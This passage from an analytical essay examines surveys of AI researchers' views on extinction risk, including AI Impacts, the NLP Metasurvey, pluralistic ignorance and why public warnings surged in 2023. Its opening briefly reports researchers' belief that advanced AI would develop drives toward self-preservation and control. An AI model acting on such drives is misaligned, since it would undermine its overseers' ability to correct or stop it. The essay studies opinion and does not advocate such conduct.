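A researcher can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51 percent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

To test whether reading could change people's minds, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages. One was an excerpt by Russell on the danger of misaligned AI, and the comparison passage was a news article that did not mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The result is compatible with the idea that researchers needed to see a new system before the arguments would persuade them.

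### Why 2023 and not earlier

The arguments for extinction risk were public by 2014, and AI had already surprised its researchers several times. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of images would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least 20 years. A month later, Google announced a system that could caption photographs. Poggio told The New Yorker that the system only made automatic associations and did not understand what it saw. Russell told the magazine that nearly everyone he talked to was seeing progress they hadn't expected. If surprise alone were enough to make researchers warn of extinction, hundreds of them should have done so in 2015.

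A defender of this explanation can reply that beliefs may change for a long time before anyone speaks. In the table, 500 researchers silently move from 2 percent to 25 percent, and a third system like the other two would take all of them past 50 percent at once. Earlier surprises could also have changed beliefs silently. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation very flexible. By choosing the starting beliefs and likelihood ratios, one could fit it to a wave of warnings in any year, just as one can choose thresholds to make Kuran's theory fit.

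ChatGPT and GPT-4 combined more abilities than most earlier systems. AlphaGo could only play Go, so it gave researchers little evidence about whether machines would soon match people at other tasks. Researchers could test a chatbot with questions they made up in their own specialty and see its answers within seconds.

Another objection is that people who expect future evidence to worry them should already be somewhat worried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this issue, which he calls "predictable updating", in the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. Suppose that in 2021 a researcher thought there was a 50 percent chance that a system like GPT-4 would appear within two years, and knew that seeing it would raise their estimate of extinction risk to 10 percent. Even if they would have lowered their estimate to zero had no such system appeared,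 they should have put the risk at 5 percent in 2021.

GPT-4 therefore justified a large change of mind only for people who had not expected it. That may describe many university researchers, but it is less convincing as a description of the heads of AI companies. Hassabis told the CBMM panel that he had realized four or five years earlier that AI was becoming mostly a matter of engineering. He had noticed that *scaling laws*, the regular improvements that come from training larger models on more data, seemed to be holding. He was not talking about extinction, but he had less reason than Bengio to be surprised by GPT-4. People don't always reason as Bayes' rule requires, however, and Bengio, for example, avoided thinking about the risk for years.

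This explanation also relies heavily on people's own accounts of why they changed their minds, and people tend to credit evidence rather than their peers. Hinton said in the Nobel Prize organization's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, that he was "very good at ignoring what other people say". Scientists admire this quality, so many of them probably overestimate it in themselves.

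Older records partly support Hinton's and Bengio's accounts against this objection, but both men were among the first prominent researchers to speak out. New systems could have convinced them and a few others, whose warnings then set off a cascade. So even if both men are right about their own reasons, that doesn't show why the 300th person signed the extinction statement.

Field's results also limit how much the new systems can have changed researchers' minds. Even after GPT-4, 42 percent of respondents agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to be better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Even so, many experts who had seen the same systems as Hinton did not share his alarm.

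### Where the changes should appear

If new systems changed researchers' minds, anonymous surveys from before ChatGPT should show little concern and long timelines. Concern should then have risen about as much in anonymous answers as in public statements, and it should have started rising before the famous warnings.

If new AI systems changed researchers' minds, employees of OpenAI and Google who used powerful models before their release should also have become worried earlier than university researchers did. People whose forecasts had been most wrong should have changed their minds most. A researcher in a department where nobody signed anything should have changed their mind about as much as a similar researcher in a department with many signatories.

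Surveys could best test this explanation by asking separately when AI will surpass people and how dangerous that would be. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were strong evidence about timing, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control something far more capable. If the explanation is right, researchers' expected dates should have moved much more than their views of the danger. A researcher who became much more worried about extinction without changing their timeline was probably responding to something other than faster progress, such as an argument they had not heard before or a colleague they trusted.

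## What researchers said in anonymous surveys before and after 2023

Anonymous surveys are the closest thing to a record of what AI researchers privately believed. The most useful ones come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It asked similar groups of researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, in summer 2022 before ChatGPT's release, and in autumn 2023 after the extinction statement. Their answers about the danger of advanced AI changed mostly before 2023. After that, the main change was in how soon they expected advanced AI to arrive.

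### The four surveys

Katja Grace led the AI Impacts surveys. The first, which Yudkowsky criticized in his fire alarm essay, had 352 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the next two. Between June and August 2022, the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at the same two conferences the previous year, and 738 (17 percent) replied. In October 2023 they added authors from four more conferences and journals, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. Respondents from the new venues held much the same opinions as the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the differences between the 2022 and 2023 results.

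In the autumn of 2019, a separate team, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, sent a survey to 3,030 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML and received 524 replies, or 17 percent. They reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

The AI Impacts surveys asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good", such as rapidly increasing human flourishing, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The surveys also asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, compared with how much it does now.

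| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of an extremely good outcome | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 20% | 5% | 49% |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 524 | 20% | 2% | 68% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 10% | 5% | 68% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 5% | 70% |

A median of 5 percent means that the middle respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance, not that 5 percent of researchers expected one.

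Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but AI Impacts had not posted the results on its blog by mid-April 2026.

### What changed before 2023 and what changed after

The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in all three AI Impacts surveys, but the median is a poor guide to whether opinions changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so it can stay at 5 percent even when many respondents change their answers. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or more. If another 3 percent of respondents had done so, the median would have doubled to 10 percent.

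According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of respondents who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 50 percent likely rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. The earlier figure represents only about ten people, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But other answers moved in the same direction. The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome halved. Respondents in 2022 also rated a problem described by Stuart Russell as more important than those in 2016 had. The problem is that an advanced AI system may do exactly what it is asked and produce something nobody wanted.

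Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, while public warnings multiplied, researchers' anonymous survey answers became slightly less pessimistic. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The mean probability given to such an outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent.

Support for more safety research also rose early, from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022, and then barely moved. The rise may have been complete by 2019, but Zhang and colleagues had updated the definition of safety research, describing it as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions. Some respondents may have supported that without worrying about extinction. The same may be true of the AI Impacts question, whose examples of safety research included making algorithms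 easier to interpret.

Expected dates followed a different pattern. In 2016, respondents collectively gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. In 2022 that date was 2060, but in 2023, about fourteen months after the previous survey, it was 2047.

Researchers' expected arrival dates for the technology moved more than their views of the danger, as we would expect if new AI systems changed their minds. The question about outcomes could not have detected a change in urgency, because respondents had to assume that the technology would arrive and judge its long-run effects. A researcher who came to expect it 13 years sooner could have become more worried without changing their answer.

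By a rough calculation, the earlier dates increase the risk, but only modestly compared with the jump in public warnings. In 2022 the group's forecast was a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33 percent by 2047, compared with 50 percent in the 2023 survey. For someone who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent in both years, the chance that the technology arrives by 2047 and turns out that badly would rise from about 1.7 percent to 2.5 percent.

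These results count against the theory that concern spread by social proof. If Hinton, Bengio and the other famous signatories had persuaded many colleagues that AI could wipe out humanity, more researchers should have given high probabilities in October 2023 than in summer 2022, but fewer did. These figures may still have influenced how soon researchers expected advanced AI. No AI Impacts survey took place between ChatGPT's launch and the open letters, so either could have caused the change in expected dates.

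The theory that researchers had been hiding their concern fits the survey results better, because private estimates of extinction risk were already substantial in 2022 and did not rise afterwards. But that conclusion depends on whether the respondents represented the field and whether their estimates reflected worry.

### Who answered and who did not

About five in six people invited to the survey did not take part. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary posted on a forum for effective altruists, suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had been less likely to open the survey.

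AI Impacts tried to prevent this by writing to each author individually, describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress", sending several reminders and, in 2023, offering $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Some recipients could still have guessed the subject, because the invitation named some of the organizers and linked to earlier surveys.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace replies to this and other criticisms. Her best argument concerns respondents who said they had thought "very little" or only "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they cared about the subject. Yet in 2023 their median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents, so the overall median can't be due to enthusiasts.

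That is a good defense of the survey, but it weakens the case that researchers were hiding their concern, because people who had barely thought about the subject had no worry to hide. If they give the same median answer as everyone else, we can infer very little from that median about how many researchers were hiding concern.

Grace also points out that few people quit when they reached questions about extinction. Of those who answered anything in 2023, 95 percent reached the end. This reply is weaker for the 2022 survey, which matters more here because it is the only one from shortly before ChatGPT. Only 73 percent of its respondents finished, and 559 of the 738 gave usable answers to the question about outcomes. If all the others would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10 percent chance, the share at or above 10 percent would be 36 percent instead of 48. The same assumption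 gives 37 percent for 2023, so the apparent fall between the two years could be due to people dropping out, but there would still be no sizeable rise.

People who never replied are a much larger source of uncertainty. If none of them would have given 10 percent or more, the true share in 2022 was only about 6 percent. That is implausible, because nearly everyone with a high estimate would have had to take part in a survey that concealed its subject. Still, the surveys cannot establish the share with much precision.

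Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer such requests from strangers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that the people who do answer are more junior, or keen to have their voices heard. She was right about seniority. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. This probably had little effect on the results, though, because 59 percent of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48 percent, among respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

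Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish there might have answered differently, but both surveys left out these conferences, so the omission can't explain a change between 2022 and 2023.

Critics suspect that funders such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation that promotes effective altruism and helped pay for the research, influenced the choice of questions. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please any particular funder. Even if the critics are right, a bias that was equally strong in both years would not hide a rise between them. But the bias could have changed, because by October 2023 far more researchers had heard of the dispute over extinction risk and had taken sides.

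### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He particularly objected to being told to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task, an assumption that not every AI researcher accepts.

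The question about outcomes assumed that powerful AI would exist, so people who thought it impossible had to answer about a world they didn't believe in, and their answers would look like forecasts. That is a fair objection to this question, but AI Impacts also asked about extinction without that assumption. One version asked, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", or similarly severe disempowerment. A person who thought powerful AI impossible could answer zero. The median was still 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, and 47 percent of those who saw this version in 2023 gave at least 10 percent.

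Dietterich's refusal also shows how opposition to the questions could have distorted the sample. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Counting all of them as unconcerned would lower the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10 percent or more from 38 percent to about 32 percent. Researchers who refused without opening it, perhaps because they remembered an earlier survey, are impossible to count.

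Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey questions and later regretted it. He complained that they encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems. An anonymous answer can fall short of a private belief, since respondents may give a number because the form has a box for one and later disown it.

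Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In the *FAQ* she added that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried. Even rough guesses can disprove that, because a researcher confident that AI is safe would not answer 5 or 10 percent.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". His doubt matters more for judging how dangerous AI is than for finding out what researchers thought, since people hold many beliefs they have never analyzed carefully. But researchers who had given their estimates little thought are less likely to have been hiding them.

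The answers to the extinction questions support the suspicion that many were improvised. AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents a narrower version, which asked about human extinction or disempowerment caused by people's "inability to control future advanced AI systems". This outcome can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, because it is one of the ways that could happen. Yet the median answer was 10 percent for the narrower question and 5 percent for the broader one. The answers differed less than the medians suggest, since 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent on the narrower question and 47 percent did on the broader one, and a difference that small can move the median from one round number to the next. Still, the narrower question didn't produce lower estimates, as it should have.

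A different experiment, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a far larger effect. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of some rare events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Some critics conclude that people who say "5 percent" may only mean "very unlikely". Grace replies that someone who felt they had to enter a whole number for a tiny chance would choose 0 or 1, and that many respondents gave much more than 5 percent. AI researchers are also more used to working with probabilities than the average graduate. Her reply is convincing for answers of 20 or 50 percent, but less so for answers of 5 percent.

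She accepts that nobody can tell how much of the "extremely bad" category referred to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. The extinction statement named only extinction, so the surveys probably overstate how many people already agreed with its wording.

### High estimates and low alarm

More than a third of researchers gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10 percent chance, so one might expect many of them to have been frightened. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the answers seemingly contradictory. He wrote that he would have "extreme" concern if he believed in a 10 percent chance of extinction, which he did.

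Most respondents' answers did not suggest that they were frightened of extinction. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh for "extreme" concern, behind problems such as false information and economic inequality. When asked what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower progress and 39 percent chose faster. More than half said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

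These answers can be consistent. Many respondents expected the technology to be decades away. They also saw large potential benefits, and in 2023 nearly two-thirds gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Researchers who thought one person's choices would make no difference had little reason to change their work. In 2023, 54 percent called the problem Russell described very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

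Another possibility is that many respondents did not fully believe the probabilities they gave, much as Bengio once accepted Russell's argument without feeling worried by it. Their answers could make them appear concerned even if they were not worried.

Surveys that let researchers choose their own worries find much less concern about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the free-text answers into about 50 categories. Only 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Five percent named hype.

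The same survey found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks. Nine percent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers have more ordinary concerns than the public debate suggests, and they criticize AI Impacts for asking people to forecast catastrophes.

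Their 3 percent does not measure how many researchers take extinction seriously, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Related fears also fell into other categories, with 4 percent writing about keeping AI under human control or aligned with human values, 2 percent about superintelligent or sentient AI, and 1 percent about people losing their power to act. Even if none of these answers overlapped, the total would be only about 10 percent.

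O'Donovan and colleagues' sample also has problems. They wrote to 99,516 authors of papers on an online archive, offered no payment, and reported a response rate of 7.6 percent, which includes everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 percent, counting only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed. Both figures are well below the 15 percent that AI Impacts achieved in 2023.

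AI researchers also appear fairly calm in other recent surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. Another 21 percent were simply positive, compared with 4 percent of the public. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, a belief that gave them a reason not to be alarmed.

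More recent evidence points the other way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic than the current speed or faster progress would. The questions differ, so the exact increase is uncertain. AI also progressed rapidly in the three years between the surveys, so researchers' views in 2026 are weak evidence of what they were hiding in 2022.

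The estimated share of concerned researchers therefore depends heavily on what counts as concern.

| Measure of concern | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | AI Impacts, 2022 | 48% |
| At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | AI Impacts, 2023 | 38% |
| Slower AI progress would make them most optimistic | AI Impacts, 2023 | 35% |
| At least a 50% chance of an extremely bad outcome | AI Impacts, 2022 | 9% |
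| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 9% |
| Existential risk is their greatest worry | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3% |

None of these measures exactly captures hidden concern, meaning worries people would have voiced if they had felt free to. The first two probably overcount it, since they include people who had barely thought about the subject. The last undercounts it, because people can hide their second-greatest worry too.

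### Concern and willingness to speak

The share of researchers who express concern in public is the product of two other shares:

share publicly concerned = share privately concerned × share of those who speak

In an example with invented figures, 36 percent of researchers are privately concerned one year, and 5 percent of those concerned say so in public. The next year, 40 percent are concerned, and 25 percent of them say so in public.

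| | Privately concerned | Of those, share who speak | Publicly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 36% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Second year | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| If only private concern had changed | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| If only speaking had changed | 36% | 25% | 9% |

Public concern rises by 8.2 percentage points. The increase in private concern alone would have raised it by 0.2 points, and the increase in speaking alone would have raised it by 7.2. The remaining 0.8 comes from the two together, because newly concerned people also speak at the higher rate. An outsider who saw only the last column might think researchers had become more than five times as worried.

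The share of concerned researchers who spoke publicly is unknown, but the AI Impacts surveys suggest that changes in private concern contributed little to the rise in public concern in 2023. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell, and support for more safety research rose by only two percentage points. If public concern multiplied while private concern stayed about level, most of the increase must have come from researchers having more willingness or opportunity to speak.

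The 48 percent in 2022 was about 270 researchers. That survey went to only half the authors at two conferences, and most of those contacted did not respond. The extinction statement had just over 350 names when it was released, and many of those were not AI researchers. Researchers who already gave high estimates in the summer of 2022 could therefore have filled the list without anyone changing their mind, though nobody has shown that the same people signed.

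The formula leaves out people like Schneier, who signed without being concerned. If 60 percent of researchers were unconcerned and 2 percent of those signed anyway, they would add 1.2 percentage points to public concern, a noticeable part of the 10 percent in the invented example.

A low rate of speaking publicly does not prove that any researchers felt silenced, because speaking takes an occasion as well as willingness. Suppose that in the first year 10 percent of concerned researchers had an occasion, such as a call from a reporter or a letter to sign, and half of them used it. If 50 percent had an occasion in the second year and half of them used it, the share who spoke would rise from 5 to 25 percent with no change in willingness.

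In 2023, media attention to AI rose tenfold after ChatGPT's launch, and the Center for AI Safety offered researchers a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that they could endorse in seconds. Before that, a computer vision specialist who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent would have had to write an article or raise the matter unprompted to say so publicly, which most people don't do for every risk they believe in.

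Researchers may also have thought extinction risk too remote or speculative to raise. This fits the answers of those who gave high estimates but did not consider Russell's problem more valuable to work on now than other problems. Researchers who thought this would not have been falsifying their preferences, because they had no strong wish to speak.

Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests how many people speak out when their view is respectable. In 2019, 58 percent of their respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Campaigners and scientists had openly criticized such weapons for years, so the view carried little stigma. Yet only 25 percent said they would speak out publicly to the media or online if their own organization decided to work on them. People usually do less than they say they would,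 so the share who would actually speak out may be lower.

Even on weapons, most people who objected did not expect to say so publicly, and researchers worried about extinction before 2023 had no comparable employer decision to react to. Some of them surely kept quiet because they feared ridicule, as Krueger did at first. The AI Impacts surveys can't show how many, because respondents who gave high estimates did not have to say whether they had ever wanted to voice them.

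## Whether researchers misjudged what their colleagues believed

If Hendrycks was right that even AI researchers wrongly thought only a few of them were worried, they should have greatly underestimated one another's concern. About six months before ChatGPT's release, researchers in one branch of AI guessed their colleagues' level of concern in a survey, and on average their guesses were almost exactly right. However, the survey question was about a less specific danger than extinction, and an accurate average can hide a lot of individual error.

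### How psychologists measure pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists test whether a group misjudges its own opinions by asking each member what they think and what they think the others think. They compare the average guess with the group's own answers. In the example of ten researchers at lunch, seven are worried. If the ten guessed, on average, that 20 percent of the group was worried, the group would be underestimating its concern by 50 percentage points.

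The classic study, by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993), is about student drinking. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) summarize its results in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*. Students from all four years of college rated how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. They rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. In a representative sample, the comparison with the average student has to be mistaken, because the average student's comfort is the average of everyone's own ratings. The students also thought their peers agreed with one another more than they did.

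Schroeder and Prentice cite figures from a similar 1986 study by Perkins and Berkowitz. Students read five statements about drinking and chose the one closest to their own view. Almost two-thirds chose a moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 percent chose either of the two more permissive statements, yet over 60 percent said one of those two best described the general attitude on campus.

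Students make this mistake because they can see their classmates drinking but not their classmates' misgivings. Something similar could have happened in AI, where researchers saw their colleagues building more capable systems every year and rarely heard them express doubts.

Prentice and Miller also found signs that male students' private attitudes moved over time toward the attitude they wrongly attributed to the average student. Concern among AI researchers could have faded in the same way, so researchers may have misjudged one another ten years earlier even if their guesses in 2022 were accurate.

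### Silence about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison, because people who raise it risk looking ignorant or alarmist. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) surveyed 365 students at Pennsylvania State University and classed 7 percent as alarmed, 40 percent as concerned, 40 percent as cautious and the rest as disengaged or sceptical. In a separate group of 89 students, only 30 percent recognized that most of their fellow students were concerned.

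That result depends on counting cautious students as concerned, since the top two groups together make up just under half. A student who thought most others were not very worried would have been roughly right. The surveys of AI researchers have the same problem.

Geiger and Swim then tested whether people who made such misjudgements were also less willing to speak up. They recruited 305 students who did not doubt climate change and had earlier picked a graph showing how they thought opinion on campus was distributed. Six weeks later, the students imagined working on a class project with four others when the conversation turned to the weather. They rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely).

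Students who knew that most of their peers were concerned averaged −0.23, compared with −0.85 for those who thought most were doubtful. The second group also expected to seem less competent if they raised the subject, but no less likeable. In a further experiment with 194 students, Geiger and Swim showed each class invented results about its members' opinions, and students were more willing to join a discussion when the results matched their own view.

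The fear of seeming incompetent would probably matter at least as much to scientists, because their careers depend on others respecting their judgement. Experts can also misjudge what their colleagues believe. Geiger and Swim cite a 2015 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which found that climate scientists underestimate how concerned other experts are.

But beliefs about others explained only about 3 percent of the variation in the students' willingness to speak. Even those who correctly believed that most of their peers were concerned were, on average, slightly unlikely to raise the subject. People have many reasons besides thinking they are alone in their worry for not bringing up a global catastrophe during a class project.

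### Why guesses drift toward the middle

People can misjudge how common an opinion is even when nobody is hiding their views. Someone with no idea how common it is will often guess near 50 percent, so people tend to underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities, whatever the subject.

Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) discuss this tendency in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, and their results fit it well. They surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries and compared the participants' guesses with opinion polls. In every country, people underestimated how many of their compatriots believed that humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. The error ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia, where 71 percent believed this, to 20.8 points in Brazil, where 88 percent did. People in every country also overestimated the tiny minority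 who thought the climate was not changing at all, by 6 to 11 points.

People usually overestimate the size of minorities, and concern about extinction was probably a minority view among AI researchers. If only 10 percent had been worried, their colleagues would likely have guessed a higher figure. A guess that was clearly too low would therefore be strong evidence of pluralistic ignorance. Even if the guess was about right, researchers could have underestimated their colleagues' concern to some extent, with the usual tendency to overestimate minorities cancelling out the error.

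### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language, and includes much of the research behind ChatGPT. In May and June 2022, a team led by Julian Michael of New York University asked NLP researchers about disputes in their field and had them predict their colleagues' answers. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

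The idea came from surveys of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that a field's received wisdom may reflect only "what most people think most people think". In an earlier version of the NLP paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) gave examples of the harm this can do, including a young researcher who avoids a topic they consider important because they believe the community does not value it.

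The survey targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the past three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5 percent) took part. They marked whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with 32 statements. They could decline to take a side, but there was no neutral option. They then predicted what share of the eligible researchers would agree, choosing one of five equal ranges from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent. Michael and colleagues treated each prediction as the midpoint of its range, so a choice of 20–40 percent counted as 30.

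The statement closest to a claim about extinction was that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed, and respondents' average prediction of that share was 37 percent. Another statement was that understanding the possible development of AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. 58 percent agreed, and the average prediction was 56 percent.

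| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
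| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on insights from related sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

Michael and colleagues concluded that AGI was a known controversy, meaning that NLP researchers were divided about it and, taken together, knew they were divided.

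### Whether the survey could detect a misjudgement

The respondents' average prediction was off by at least 10 points on 19 of the 32 statements. The survey could therefore detect misjudgments, which makes the accurate predictions more informative.

The largest error concerned scaling. Only 17 percent agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve any important problem in NLP, but the average prediction was 47 percent. Respondents also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought the field should make more use of insights from related sciences such as cognitive science. They predicted 53 percent, but 82 percent agreed.

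These two errors are weak evidence of misjudgment, because both predictions are close to 50 percent, where they would be if most people had simply guessed. Errors that guessing can't explain are better evidence. For example, 67 percent agreed that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, while the average prediction was 48 percent. Uncertainty alone would pull a prediction from 67 down toward 50, but not below it. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to voice their views in public. Hendrycks's claim implies roughly the same pattern for concern about AI, but the responses on that topic did not show it.

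Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language, the same share that agreed with the statement about an AI catastrophe. Respondents overestimated support for the statement about tests by 11 points and for the one about catastrophe by only one point, so their predictions evidently contained some information about each subject.

However, the average predictions covered a narrower range than actual agreement, from 35 to 73 percent compared with 17 to 89 percent. The 37 percent predicted for an AI catastrophe was close to the lowest average for any statement. Respondents may have considered the view rare without choosing a very low range often enough to bring the average down further.

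Suppose that 40 percent of respondents had no idea how common the view was and guessed 50 percent on average. For the overall average to be 37 percent, the other 60 percent must have guessed about 28 percent, eight points too low. The survey is therefore compatible with a modest underestimate among people who thought they knew their colleagues' views. A large underestimate is harder to reconcile with the results, because if those people had believed that only 5 percent of their colleagues would agree, about 70 percent of all respondents would have had to be guessing blindly.

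The choice of statements may also have made the predictions look more accurate. One of the organizers, replying to a reader of their forum post *Survey of NLP Researchers*, explained that people who tried out early drafts had often pushed for wording that seemed controversial. Someone who reads such a statement will naturally guess that opinion is divided. This can't be the whole explanation, since respondents were wrong about many of the other statements, which went through the same process.

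### What an accurate average can hide

The average prediction can be accurate even if every respondent is wrong. If 55 percent of respondents had chosen the lowest range and 45 percent had chosen 60–80 percent, the average would have been 37 percent, although nobody had chosen the range containing the true figure. Something similar happened with government regulation, where the average prediction was only six points too low, but 31 percent of respondents thought that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree, when 41 percent did.

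The worried researchers' guesses matter most for the theory of hidden concern, because they are the ones who might have been silencing themselves. Suppose that the 36 percent who thought a catastrophe plausible guessed that 20 percent of their colleagues agreed, while everyone else guessed 47 percent. The average guess would still be about 37 percent, but the worried researchers would have greatly underestimated how many colleagues shared their view. This pattern is possible but not the likeliest, because people more often overestimate how many others agree with them.

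A researcher might also judge the whole field correctly but misjudge their own laboratory. In Geiger and Swim's study, students' willingness to speak was related to what they thought other students believed, but not to what they thought the American public believed. The opinions that matter most to a doctoral student may be those of a supervisor and a few labmates, but the metasurvey's questions covered only the field as a whole.

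The comparison also depends on whether the 327 respondents were typical of the researchers whose views they were predicting. Fifty-eight percent lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional society. Eight percent lived in Asia or the Pacific, versus 26 percent of members. Nearly three-quarters worked in academia. The organizers recruited through conference flyers, a members' mailing list and personal emails to 568 prolific authors, but respondents most often heard about the survey on Twitter.

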